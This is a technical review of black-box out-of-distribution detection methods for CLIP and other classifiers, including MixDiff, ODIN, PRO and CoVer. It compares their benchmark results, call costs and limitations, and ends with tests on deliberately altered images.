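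The benchmarks differ in ways the averages don't show. On the two CIFAR+ benchmarks, the small improvement comes almost entirely from the target's blends, not the references. On the other three, the blends alone make detection worse than plain entropy, but adding the references makes it better than plain entropy. This may be because the four kinds of vehicle in CIFAR+ remain about equally recognizable after blending, while the classes in the other benchmarks differ more.

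With fixed auxiliary inputs, the references only correct for differences between classes. If most of the gain depends on this correction, a user might get some of it without blending inputs. They could compute the average entropy of the unblended bus references, subtract it from the entropy of any target labelled "bus", and do the same for the other classes. This would take one call per target. Lee and colleagues do not report such a test, so it is unclear how much blending adds to this simple correction.

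The MixDiff experiments tested whether a different combination of existing scores would be enough by adding entropy and MSP, with a weight tuned on Caltech101. This sum scored 89.1%, the same as entropy alone. That rules out one simple formula but not others. MCM, for example, uses the same probabilities and gets 89.6%.

The source of the auxiliary inputs made little difference. Other photographs from the same batch and other references of the predicted class both gave 89.9%, and random ID photographs gave 89.7%. The version for users without labelled references, which selects them by comparing probabilities, also scored 89.7%.

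MixDiff supplements the base score rather than replacing it. Lee and colleagues measured the difference between blends on its own, using unaltered photographs, as part of their tests of deliberately altered ones. It scored 88.2% on CIFAR10 and 78.1% on CIFAR100, compared with 89.9% and 79.9% for entropy, the base score. Adding the two together gave 90.6% and 81.1%, so each contains information the other lacks.

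### Blending embeddings instead of photographs

When the model returned embeddings, Lee and colleagues blended these instead of the photographs. With random ID photographs as auxiliary inputs, the average AUROC with entropy was 90.0%. The closest comparison is blending photographs with random ID auxiliaries, which averaged 89.7%. Blending embeddings did at least as well on all five benchmarks. Blending photographs within the batch scored 89.9% with entropy and 88.9% with MSP, compared with 88.7% for blending embeddings with MSP.

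Blending embeddings bypasses the image network, and the remaining step is linear unless the blended embedding is rescaled to a length of one. Lee and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled it.

The rescaling would make some difference, but probably not a helpful one. If two embeddings of length one have a similarity of 0.6, an equal blend has a length of 0.894, so restoring it to one multiplies every logit by 1.12. With a similarity of 0.8, the factor is 1.05. The less a target resembles the auxiliary inputs, the more the rescaling would enlarge the blend's logits and raise the confidence of its prediction. If the auxiliary inputs are in-distribution photographs, this would tend to make unfamiliar targets look more familiar.

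The rescaling is unlikely to explain the gain, so the result supports the earlier suspicion that the image network's response to mixed pictures adds little. It does not prove this, because two methods can reach the same average by correcting different errors. The result is still useful to users whose API returns embeddings, because the gain requires no extra calls for the target.

### Which errors MixDiff corrects

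On unaltered photographs, MixDiff improved on entropy most when CLIP had misclassified many of the ID inputs. Lee and colleagues built ID sets in which CLIP had mislabelled a chosen share of the photographs, such as a bus labelled "car". They then measured how well entropy separated these sets from OOD photographs, with and without MixDiff.

| Share of misclassified ID photographs | Entropy | MixDiff with entropy | Gain |
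|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.2% | 72.1% | 6.8 points |
| 75% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 5.7 points |
| 50% | 79.0% | 83.5% | 4.5 points |
| 25% | 85.7% | 89.1% | 3.4 points |
| 0% | 89.1% | 89.7% | 0.6 points |

The last row seems to be the ordinary test set, not a set without errors. Its entropy result, 89.11%, equals the ordinary average, and CLIP misclassifies about 12% of the ID photographs in that set.

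The numbers for MixDiff are also inconsistent with each other. AUROC is an average over pairs, so the result for a mixed set must be the weighted average of the results for its misclassified and correctly classified photographs. The entropy results fit this, since the first four rows imply an AUROC of about 92.6% for correctly classified photographs and therefore about 89.2% for a set with 12% errors, close to the reported 89.1%. For MixDiff, the same rows imply 94.9% for correctly classified photographs and about 92% for the ordinary set, but the reported value is 89.7%.

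Something other than the share of errors must therefore have changed between the constructed sets and the ordinary one. The cause may be the auxiliary inputs, which were random ID photographs and may also have come from the constructed sets. Until somebody repeats the test with everything else held fixed, the 6.8 points are weak evidence of how much MixDiff helps with misclassified photographs.

Even at face value, this test does not show that MixDiff corrects overconfidence on OOD inputs, because only the ID photographs changed and the OOD photographs were the same kind throughout. Entropy does badly on misclassified ID photographs because CLIP's predictions for them are often uncertain, which makes them look OOD. MixDiff can improve on entropy here by giving those ID photographs lower OOD scores, which reduces false alarms.

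The argument about brittle features, if anything, implies the opposite. If CLIP labels a bus "car" because of features that only resemble a car's, blending should disturb the prediction more than it does for real cars, and the bus's OOD score should rise. Lee and colleagues' broader version of the idea could explain the result. They suggest that a distracting feature can also make the model unsure about an ID photograph. If blending weakens the distraction more than the real features of the bus, the model might become relatively more confident about the blend.

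Whatever the explanation, someone who relies on the detector to catch wrong answers would not want this improvement, because it makes the detector more likely to accept the misclassified bus.

The comparison of photographs with similar top probabilities is better evidence about overconfidence. Even in groups that MSP would classify as in-distribution, the OOD photographs had higher MixDiff scores on average. But averages can differ even when most individual scores overlap. Suppose the OOD photographs in a group score 0.05 higher on average than the ID photographs, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.20. A random OOD photograph would then outscore a random ID photograph only 57% of the time. A difference this modest would be consistent with the almost unchanged FPR95.

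Lee and colleagues also found that MixDiff's scores correlate less with the other scores than those do with each other. They take this as a sign that MixDiff adds information, and report that MixDiff and another score misjudge the same input less often than either score misjudges an input. The second result would hold for any two scores that don't make identical mistakes. If entropy misjudges 30% of photographs and a coin toss misjudges half of those, both are wrong on only 15%, although the coin toss contains no information. Noise would also have a low correlation with the other scores. The improvement in AUROC from adding MixDiff to entropy is a more reliable sign that MixDiff contributes information.

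### Larger models and uncertain references

MixDiff improved detection by a similar amount on four versions of CLIP. In these tests, the model returned probabilities, and the auxiliary inputs were other references of the predicted class.

| CLIP version | Accuracy on ID photographs | Entropy | MixDiff with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 73.4% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| RN50x4 | 78.2% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
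| ViT-B/32 | 87.7% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 92.6% | 93.4% | 94.2% |

On ViT-L/14, MixDiff reduces the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 6.6% to 5.8%, a larger relative reduction than on the weaker models. MixDiff therefore still helps as CLIP improves, at least within this range. But switching from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raises the AUROC of plain entropy by 4.3 points, about five times as much as MixDiff does. If a provider offers both a small and a large model, paying for one call to the large one may be better than using MixDiff with the small one.

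MixDiff also needs references that the model classifies with some confidence. Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 by choosing references only from the ID photographs about which CLIP was most uncertain, and they list the dependence on confident references among the method's limitations. If the model is barely confident that the bus references show buses, their blends are a poor guide to how its output for an ordinary bus should change under blending. A user can check the model's confidence in each reference with one call before querying the model with any blends.

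### Customers' messages

For text, Lee and colleagues used four datasets of messages sorted by intent, or what the customer wants. CLINC150 covers ten general areas such as travel, Banking77 covers banking, ACID contains messages to an insurance company, and TOP contains requests about navigation and events. The researchers randomly chose 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents to treat as ID, ten times for each share, and each time trained a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards.

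| Dataset | Entropy | MixDiff with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 93.29% | 93.67% |
| Banking77 | 85.59% | 85.98% |
| ACID | 88.87% | 89.13% |
| TOP | 90.02% | 90.68% |
| Average | 89.44% | 89.87% |

The average gain was 0.43 points, about half the gain for photographs. The gains were again very consistent. MixDiff improved 47 of the 48 results across four base scores, four datasets and three shares of ID intents, and left the other unchanged. The largest gain was 1.3 points, for MSP on TOP with 75% of the intents treated as ID.

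The choice of base score hardly mattered for text. Without MixDiff, the four averages were between 89.36% and 89.44%, so switching between these scores could not have matched MixDiff's improvement.

However, a remote user could not have tuned MixDiff this way for the messages. Lee and colleagues removed some of the intents from the training data, trained new classifiers without them, and used these classifiers to choose the settings. A remote user can remove classes from CLIP's list without changing the model, but cannot retrain somebody else's message classifier. They would have to adopt settings from another dataset, as in the photograph tests, and the paper does not show how much of the 0.43 points would remain.

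### Evidence since 2024

No one appears to have independently tested MixDiff since its publication. Later research on CLIP has mostly used larger benchmarks, and its results suggest that average results on small photographs may not carry over to other tasks.

In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors on 17 ID datasets and three models that, like CLIP, match images with text. The detectors' ranking changed repeatedly with the dataset and the model. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. On a set of bird photographs, MCM's FPR95 was 23% and MaxLogit's was 2%, but MCM did better than MaxLogit on ImageNet.

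They attribute the reversals to two properties of the logits: how well the image matches its best class in absolute terms, which MaxLogit measures, and how far that match stands out from the rest, which MCM measures. Which property better separates ID from OOD images depends on the task. MixDiff adds about a point to the chosen base score, so it can't make up for choosing one that is 20 points worse than the alternative. Its consistent gains on five benchmarks with similar photographs also don't show how it would behave where its base score fails.

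MixDiff has trouble when the model is uncertain about the reference images, as it would be with satellite images. De la Jara and colleagues found that no class phrase stands out clearly even for in-distribution satellite images, and that MCM performs close to chance on them.

The length of the class list also matters. De la Jara and colleagues found that adding classes changes how MaxLogit compares with MCM, even when the model stays the same. Lee and colleagues' lists had 4 to 20 classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000. MixDiff's performance on a list as long as ImageNet's is unknown, and its references alone would take 1.47 million calls at the tuned settings.

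Methods with more access have produced much larger gains on ImageNet, though not on every test set. *OODD* (2025) builds a dictionary from CLIP embeddings of the images during testing, which a user without embeddings cannot do. Combined with MCM, it reduced FPR95 from 30.9% to 2.2% on iNaturalist photographs of plants. On Places, which contains photographs of scenes, FPR95 stayed at about 45% and AUROC fell from 89.8% to 87.1%.

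## Perturbing the input without a reference

MixDiff compares how two inputs respond to the same perturbation. Other detectors perturb only the target and use the change in its score, so they can judge a suspected bus without photographs of real buses. Two of them, ODIN and PRO, shift an image slightly along the model's gradients, ODIN to raise the model's confidence and PRO to lower it. An API returns no gradients, so a remote user needs a substitute, such as blurring the picture or estimating the gradients from thousands of calls.

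### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combined a high temperature with a small change to the input. For each pixel value, the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the top probability. ODIN moves every value by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises it:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log S(x))

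S(x) is the top probability after temperature scaling, and the confidence score is the top probability for the altered image x̃. If ε is small, the logarithm of the top probability rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Liang and colleagues found that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, this sum tended to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same confidence.

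Suppose a bus and a train both start with a top probability of 0.80, and the sums are 150 for the bus and 50 for the train. With ε = 0.001, the bus's top probability rises to 0.93 and the train's to 0.84, so a threshold can now separate them.

In the original results, with CIFAR-10 as ID and cropped TinyImageNet photographs as OOD, ODIN reduced the share of OOD images that passed from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%. ODIN helped much less when the OOD classes resembled the ID classes. On a network trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the share of images from the other 20 classes that passed fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

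Liang and colleagues also tuned the temperature and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images, which a real user would not have. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) introduced a way to choose ε without OOD data.

For their 2025 paper on PRO, Chen and colleagues tested ODIN on a different CIFAR-10 network, using a benchmark that supplies a validation set for tuning. Its average FPR95 was 63.8%, much worse than the 37.2% for MSP. They explain that ODIN raises the model's false confidence on near-OOD inputs but hardly changes the model's confidence on ID inputs, which is already high.

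This explanation is incomplete. Suppose a two-class model gives an ID image of a bus a top probability of 0.99 and an OOD image of a train 0.85. If ODIN raises each image's top logit by one relative to the other class, the probabilities become 0.996 and 0.94. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 6, but the bus still ranks above the train, so neither AUROC nor FPR95 would change. For ODIN to do worse than MSP, the scores of some OOD inputs must rise enough to overtake those of ID inputs. This could happen with near-OOD inputs if a tiny change makes a train's windows look more like a bus's.

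### PRO

PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection) searches for the lowest confidence near the original image. Its premise is that a small perturbation can change the score of an OOD input more than that of an ID input. If g(x) is a confidence score, such as the top probability, the largest change within a distance ε is

Δ(x) = max |g(x) − g(x + δ)|, where no pixel value in δ exceeds ε in size

and the premise is that the average of Δ is larger for OOD inputs:

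E_OOD[Δ(x)] > E_ID[Δ(x)]

The algorithm approximates the search in a few steps:

1. Compute the confidence score of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score, and score the new image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new image until the image has moved K times.
5. Keep the lowest of the K + 1 scores. Reversing its sign gives the OOD score.

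For example, the top probability for an image of a train might go from 0.93 to 0.81, 0.72 and 0.75, while that for a bus goes from 0.93 to 0.92, 0.91 and 0.91. PRO gives the train 0.72 and the bus 0.91. It keeps the minimum instead of the last score because a step can overshoot. Chen and colleagues found that large steps often raised the confidence of OOD images even though the gradient pointed towards lower confidence. They used at most seven steps.

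The table shows averages over six OOD datasets for two CIFAR-10 models. For comparison, it includes KNN, which measures an input's distance to training images in the model's feature space.

| Detector | Standard model, FPR95 | Standard model, AUROC | Robust model, FPR95 | Robust model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.2% | 89.8% | 32.9% | 91.6% |
| PRO with MSP | 31.4% | 90.1% | 26.4% | 91.6% |
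| GEN | 41.0% | 90.3% | 42.9% | 92.1% |
| PRO with GEN | 29.6% | 91.8% | 19.8% | 95.0% |
| ODIN | 63.8% | 86.3% | 68.7% | 78.8% |
| KNN | 27.5% | 92.2% | 30.0% | 93.3% |

With MSP, PRO lowered FPR95 by about six points but barely changed AUROC, whereas MixDiff raised AUROC and left FPR95 almost unchanged. PRO's gain on the standard model came mostly from the harder datasets. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, it lowered MSP's FPR95 from 53.1% to 38.2%, but with handwritten digits, FPR95 rose from 23.6% to 28.7%.

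Chen and colleagues describe the robust model as adversarially trained, meaning that its training included images altered to maximize its error. They prove that if the average worst-case loss on ID inputs is below some value L, the average worst-case top probability is above e^(−L). With L = 0.1, it is above 90%. OOD inputs have no such guarantee, so PRO should separate the two better. However, they chose the model for its accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as noise and blur, whereas the proof assumes worst-case robustness. On two other robust models, both ensembles, PRO worsened MSP's FPR95 from 21.4% to 23.1% and from 25.2% to 29.1%.

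The benefit mostly disappears on ImageNet. With a standard model, PRO changed MSP's FPR95 from 65.7% to 65.0% on near-OOD photographs and from 51.5% to 52.9% on far-OOD ones. ODIN worsened near-OOD detection, with an FPR95 of 72.5%, but improved far-OOD detection, with 44.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute PRO's weaker results to the number of classes, because the same perturbation changed ID scores more in models with more classes. PRO did somewhat better on an ImageNet model trained with heavily altered images, where it lowered entropy's near-OOD FPR95 from 64.7% to 61.7%.

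### Why a larger average drop may not help

PRO's inequality can hold even when the search doesn't improve detection. In a linear model with two classes, the largest possible drop in the logit is the same for every input. Suppose this drop is 1, an ID input has a logit of 6, and an OOD input has a logit of 2. The ID input's top probability falls from 0.998 to 0.993, and the OOD input's falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The OOD input's probability falls far more, as PRO's premise requires, but only because softmax is flatter near 100%. As long as the predicted class stays the same, the search preserves the order of all inputs in this model, so AUROC would not improve.

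To improve the ranking, the search must lower the confidence of some OOD inputs more than that of ID inputs with similar confidence. ODIN's premise implies the opposite for a tiny step. In the earlier example, a step in PRO's direction would lower the bus's confidence from 0.80 to 0.69 and the train's only to 0.76. This may not carry over to PRO, because its several steps may reach inputs where the initial gradient is a poor guide, and because the two papers used different networks. PRO's lower FPR95 on CIFAR-10 shows that it does change the ranking there, which is better evidence for the method than the inequality.

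### Estimating gradients from calls

A remote user could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the score changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so three PRO steps would take 9,220 calls, or about $14 per image at the price used earlier for MixDiff. For a 224 × 224 image, a common input size, they would take 451,588 calls and cost about $677. *Adapting in the Dark*, which studies how to adapt black-box models to new data, sets a single call per input as the ideal.

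Even with exact gradients, the perturbation might be lost when the image is saved for upload. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels. For MSP on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues list three steps of 0.0003, measured after normalization. If normalization divides the values by about 0.25, which is typical, the total change is about 6% of one level. Saving the image at its original size would round this away, so the API would receive the same image with or without the perturbation. ODIN's ε of 0.0012 is at most a third of a level, so it would be rounded away too.

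No published test of PRO or ODIN seems to use gradients estimated from API calls. The number of calls required makes such a test unattractive, and perturbations large enough to survive rounding could behave differently from the small ones these methods normally use.

### Random noise

Random noise needs no gradients, but it is a weak substitute for searching for the worst direction. If the gradient is spread evenly over all the pixel values, randomly raising or lowering each value by ε typically changes the score only 1/55 as much as PRO's first step on a CIFAR-10 image, and about 1/388 as much on a 224 × 224 image. The noise must therefore be much stronger than PRO's perturbation to have a similar effect, and a handful of random attempts will almost never include the worst direction.

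*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) tested adding noise on a CIFAR-10 model, using images that an attack had altered to mislead the detector. Under a mild attack, FPR95 was 59.5% with five noisy samples per image, 58.3% with ten and 58.4% with 25. Under a stronger attack, it was about 88% for all three. A user would therefore gain little by paying for more than five or ten calls per image. Because the test concerned deliberate attacks, it does not show how much adding noise helps with ordinary images.

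### Flips, blurs and fog

Test-time augmentation means sending a model several altered versions of an input. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, used it with only black-box access. They sent each image unaltered and in five altered versions: flipped, blurred, greyscale, with more contrast, and with adjusted brightness. A correct answer should change less across these versions than a wrong one.

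Measuring how far the probabilities moved under one alteration detected wrong answers at best about as well as MSP. In Bahat and Shakhnarovich's experiments, this measure's AUROC was between 70.8% and 80.9%, compared with 80.7% for MSP. The improvement came from a small neural network they trained to recognize errors from all six outputs, which reached 84.6%. The same kind of network reached 81.3% with only the original image's output.

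They also tested photographs from new classes, where their method raised the AUROC from 71.5% for MSP to 76.2%. However, they counted misclassified ID photographs as positives too. The classifiers were right on only 57% of ID photographs, so if all ten classes were equally common, about 63% of the positives were these mistakes. It is therefore unclear how much the method helps with OOD inputs alone.

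To train the detector for new classes, they held out each possible pair of known classes in turn and trained a stand-in classifier on the remaining classes. With eight known classes, this took 28 classifiers. A CLIP user could instead remove pairs from the list of classes, as when tuning MixDiff. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) also found that wrong answers were less stable, and used a trained network to detect natural errors.

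CoVer, the method in *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), averages the confidence scores of the original image and corrupted copies, and needs no trained detector. Zhang and colleagues observed that corruption lowered confidence more on overconfident OOD images than on ID images with similar confidence. This comparison addresses the objection to PRO's inequality because the images started at about the same confidence. They suggest that the false confidence comes from fine detail, which blur and fog remove, while the larger shapes that identify an ID object survive.

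The perturbations for CLIP, with MCM as the base score, were brightness, saturation, fog and three kinds of blur, each at two strengths. This makes 12 copies per photograph, or 13 calls including the original. With ImageNet as ID, the average share of OOD photographs that passed as ID fell from 42.7% to 36.6% on CLIP ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/32, the version used in most of the MixDiff tests, it fell only from 45.8% to 44.8%. The benefit was also small for similar classes. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID and ten related ones as OOD, the share fell from 66.2% to 65.6%, and AUROC dropped slightly.

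Most of the calls may be unnecessary. On ViT-B/16, averaging the original with a single heavy-fog copy took two calls and gave 36.9%, almost as good as 12 copies. But a user has to know which corruption to choose. Heavy elastic distortion raised the share to 55.3%, and heavy spatter raised it to 48.5%. Zhang and colleagues selected corruptions using photographs of house numbers as OOD examples, and they have no general rule for choosing them.

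*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy, which needs logits, with measures of how easily the prediction changes near a class boundary and how consistent it is under transformations. Across four ImageNet-scale models, it had the highest average AUROC of 15 detectors on adversarially shifted inputs, though the attack did not adapt to the detector. On standard benchmarks, it was competitive but not clearly ahead.

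### A reference or a search

If fog hides bicycles more than buses, CoVer lowers the scores of all bicycles, including real ones. References would correct for this, as they do in MixDiff, but the user has to collect them for every class on the list. PRO and CoVer compute scores without references, but the user still needs some ID examples to set the threshold and a validation set to choose the perturbation.

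The need for a reference may depend on the kind of perturbation. Averaging the scores of an input and 12 corrupted copies ranks inputs in the same order as adding 12 times the copies' average score to the input's own, which is MixDiff's formula without references and with γ = 12. That version of MixDiff did no better than entropy alone, yet CoVer improves on MCM. Mixup probably creates larger differences between classes that the references have to correct, because a bus in light fog is still plainly a bus, but a blend of a bus and a bicycle may not be.

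No published study appears to compare the two designs on equal terms. Lee and colleagues published MixDiff before PRO existed, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline. Results can't be compared across papers either, because MixDiff's tests used CLIP with short class lists, PRO's used conventional classifiers, and CoVer's main tests used all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A fair test for API users would give both designs the same model, class list and number of calls. With 13 calls per photograph, for example, CoVer could use its 12 copies and MixDiff 12 auxiliary inputs at one weight.

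The same test could include a combination of the two. A user could apply the same fog and blur to images of known buses, then subtract their average score from the score of any target labelled "bus". With 15 references per class and 12 corruptions, this would take 180 calls per class in advance, or 3,600 for 20 classes. Each target would still take only 13 calls.

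## What a model's outputs cannot reveal

Every detector described so far relies on what a classifier returns for a photograph or for altered copies of it. If the classifier returns the same probabilities for a train as for a real bus, no formula applied to those probabilities can separate the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that such cases are common and that no better formula will fix them.

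### Uncertain is not the same as unfamiliar

MSP and entropy measure a model's uncertainty about which listed class to choose, but the user wants to know whether the photograph belongs to any of them. Uncertainty is often high for an unfamiliar photograph, but not always, and it can also be high for a familiar one.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. These photographs are in-distribution because they come from the same collection as the training photographs, but it is reasonable for a model to divide its probability among those classes. In the 2025 paper, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's list.

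The opposite error, high confidence on an out-of-distribution input, is more dangerous. A small network trained only to tell cars from trucks labelled photographs of dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence it had on real trucks. Its training had rewarded features that separate cars from trucks, but not features that separate trucks from dogs. Larger models make similar errors. Logit-based scores from ImageNet classifiers did little better than guessing at detecting that close-up photographs of striped surfaces were out-of-distribution.

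Access to a model's internal features does not always help. One network learned to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance (the distance to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary) had an AUROC of 53.7%. The logits are computed from these features, so two photographs with the same features get the same logits.

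### How much error is unavoidable

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* estimates how much the features themselves limit detection by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both ID and OOD features, which a real detector would not have. The "irreducible error" is one minus the oracle's AUROC on new photographs. An AUROC of 94%, for example, would mean an error of 6%, because the oracle ranks 6% of ID-OOD pairs wrongly even after training on OOD examples.

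The largest model in these tests was a version of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels on a huge collection of internet pictures. Its irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%. The best ordinary detector did clearly worse than the oracle, so most of the detector's errors came from failing to use information that the features contained.

Calling the error "irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw a straight boundary between ID and OOD features, and a curved boundary might separate them better. The error is therefore only an estimate of the limit, and it applies only to detectors that use the features of the original photograph. MixDiff sends blends to the model, and the features of a blend can contain information that the original features lack.

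### What defenders of these detectors can answer

A defender could reply that users care whether an answer is reliable, not where the photograph came from. If a model gives similar probabilities to "keyboard" and "mouse" for the photograph of the desk, a warning may be useful even though the photograph is in-distribution. A pencil sketch that the model labels correctly needs no warning, even if it is out-of-distribution.

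This reply works well against one of the paper's own examples. BART, a 2019 language model, had learned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution sentence pairs, the detectors also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may have classified many of these pairs correctly, and accepting them is a failure only if their origin matters. The detectors also accepted 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, according to the paper's table (over 92% according to its text). Accepting those is harder to defend, because QNLI pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, which is a different task.

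Making a model better at detecting unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at handling them. One method trains the model to be unsure about a varied set of outside images. In the paper's tests, this improved detection on most OOD datasets with new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. A user who wants correct labels for sketches might prefer the model without this training.

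The reply does not help with the train, because a high probability for "bus" is equally misleading whether the user asks about reliability or origin.

Defenders can also point out that a score may be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. MSP averaged an AUROC of about 82% on the ImageNet classifiers discussed earlier, which is far better than guessing. The paper's examples prove that confident errors can occur, but examples from a network trained only on cars and trucks give little evidence of how often a model trained on millions of varied pictures will make such errors.

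Better models do help. MSP accepted 83% of the ImageNet-OOD photographs on ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% on the largest DINOv2 model, which is still poor. The paper also found that performance jumped for models whose earlier training had included photographs from the supposedly unseen classes. Large commercial models have probably been trained on pictures of most things a user will send, so this favourable case may be common.

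### What the output layer discards

*CORE* describes how a difference inside a model can be absent from its output. The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit by multiplying every internal feature by a weight and adding the results. A feature with a weight of zero for every class has no effect on any logit.

Suppose a classifier for buses, cars and bicycles has four features, one of which detects roads. All three vehicles appear on roads, so this feature doesn't help tell them apart, and the last layer gives it no weight.

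| | Rows of windows | Wheels | Road | Rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a bus | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Features of a train | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights for "bus" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights for "car" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights for "bicycle" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If two photographs differ only in features that the model's last layer ignores, they get the same logits. For example, both might get logits of 5, 2 and 1, and therefore a probability of 93.6% for "bus".

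CORE splits the features into a component along the predicted class's weights, which determines that class's logit, and a remainder, which the logit ignores. It computes the average direction of the remainder for each class from known ID examples. A new photograph's membership score is the cosine of the angle between its remainder and that average. In the example, the bus's remainder consists only of road and the train's only of rails. If the average bus is like this one, the bus scores 1 and the train scores 0. CORE then rescales the membership score and the energy score to comparable ranges and adds them.

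Combining energy with the membership score gave an average AUROC of 84.9% across five classifiers, compared with 80.6% for energy alone and 81.3% for the membership score alone. The gain was largest where confident errors were most common. With a ResNet-50, CORE raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 92.9% on ImageNet-O, the set of confidently mislabelled photographs. It lowered the AUROC from 70.3% to 67.6% on SSB-Hard, a set of classes very similar to ImageNet's. *CORE* acknowledges that the remainder stops being useful when an OOD class resembles an ID class closely enough to share its direction.

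The remainder is only partly hidden from logit-based methods, though the paper calls it invisible to them. It is what is left of the features after removing the direction of the predicted class's weights, so it still includes directions that affect the other logits. How much is hidden depends on the number of features and classes. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet logits, so at least 1,048 directions have no effect on the output. The Vision Transformer in the same tests has 768 features, so its 1,000 logits contain all the information in the features unless its weights are redundant. The membership score still beat energy on that model, 82.3% to 79.3%, because energy did not use all the information in the output.

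A remote user who received all 1,000 probabilities unrounded could use their logarithms to compute the same Mahalanobis distance that the provider would get from the Vision Transformer's features. This works because the distance does not change when a linear formula converts one set of numbers into another without losing information. The user would also need thousands of labelled ID photographs. The effort would not be worthwhile on this model, where Mahalanobis distance averaged 77.2% and MSP averaged 79.9%.

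A short list of classes leaves much more hidden. The version of CLIP in the MixDiff experiments represents a photograph with 512 numbers but returns only 20 logits for a list of 20 classes. If the API accepts any list, the user can add phrases such as "a photo of a road" and "a photo of rails". Each phrase provides a measurement of the photograph's vector in another direction, and comparing the two new probabilities might distinguish the train from the bus in a single call.

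### When perturbing the input can help

Blending cannot expose a hidden difference in a linear model, as calculated earlier, but it can in a nonlinear network if the hidden feature affects how the visible ones respond.

Suppose the network in the example computes "rows of windows" as twice the evidence for windows plus the evidence for a road, up to a maximum of 2. The bus has one unit of each, which gives 3, cut to 2. The train has one unit of window evidence and none for a road, which also gives 2, so the maximum removes the difference between them.

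Now the user blends each photograph equally with a plain grey image that adds no evidence. This halves all the evidence, so "rows of windows" is 1.5 for the bus and 1 for the train, both below the maximum. The logits become 3.5, 1 and 0.5 for the bus and 2.5, 1 and 0.5 for the train. The probability of "bus" is now 88% for the bus and 74% for the train, so one extra call per photograph is enough to tell apart two photographs that originally had identical outputs.

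If the network instead computed "rows of windows" from the windows alone, the two blends would have the same output at every weight, and no number of calls would distinguish them. Blending with another picture would fail for the same reason, as long as the road and rails didn't affect any feature that the last layer uses.

Information can also disappear before the network processes the photograph. Many image models first shrink a picture to a fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels. If thin rails in the distance vanish at that size, they also vanish from the blends, because shrinking a blend gives the same result as blending two shrunken pictures. Enlarging the part of the photograph that shows the rails could bring them back. Similarly, if the service crops the edges of a picture, shifting the photograph before sending it could bring the lost part back into view. Whether a perturbation helps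 depends on where the information was lost.

Even a visible difference may not be useful, because real buses also vary in how they respond to blending. A drop to 74% indicates a train only if few real buses drop that far.

The oracle experiment suggests a way to measure how much the blends add. Researchers could train one classifier to separate ID from OOD photographs using only the original probabilities, and another using the probabilities of the original and its blends. If the second did no better on new photographs, the blends would add little information that such a classifier can use. The test needs labelled OOD photographs, so it would be a research tool rather than a detector. The MixDiff results give no strong reason to expect a large difference, since blending embeddings worked about as well as blending photographs.

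### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone can alter a photograph of a train so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the model's confidence changes. This is a hard test for any detector that relies on outputs, because the photograph still plainly shows a train but the output has moved in the direction that misleads the detector.

Lee and colleagues tested MixDiff on photographs altered in this way to raise the model's confidence on OOD inputs, lower it on ID inputs, or do both. Their argument about brittle features implies that blending should weaken this artificial evidence. The table gives the AUROC with entropy as the base score.

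| Dataset and detector | No alterations | ID altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, entropy | 89.9% | 47.4% | 13.8% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR10, MixDiff with entropy | 90.6% | 54.7% | 31.8% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR10, MixDiff alone | 88.2% | 61.0% | 40.3% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR100, entropy | 79.9% | 36.9% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR100, MixDiff with entropy | 81.1% | 50.3% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
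| CIFAR100, MixDiff alone | 78.1% | 58.8% | 44.2% | 27.5% |

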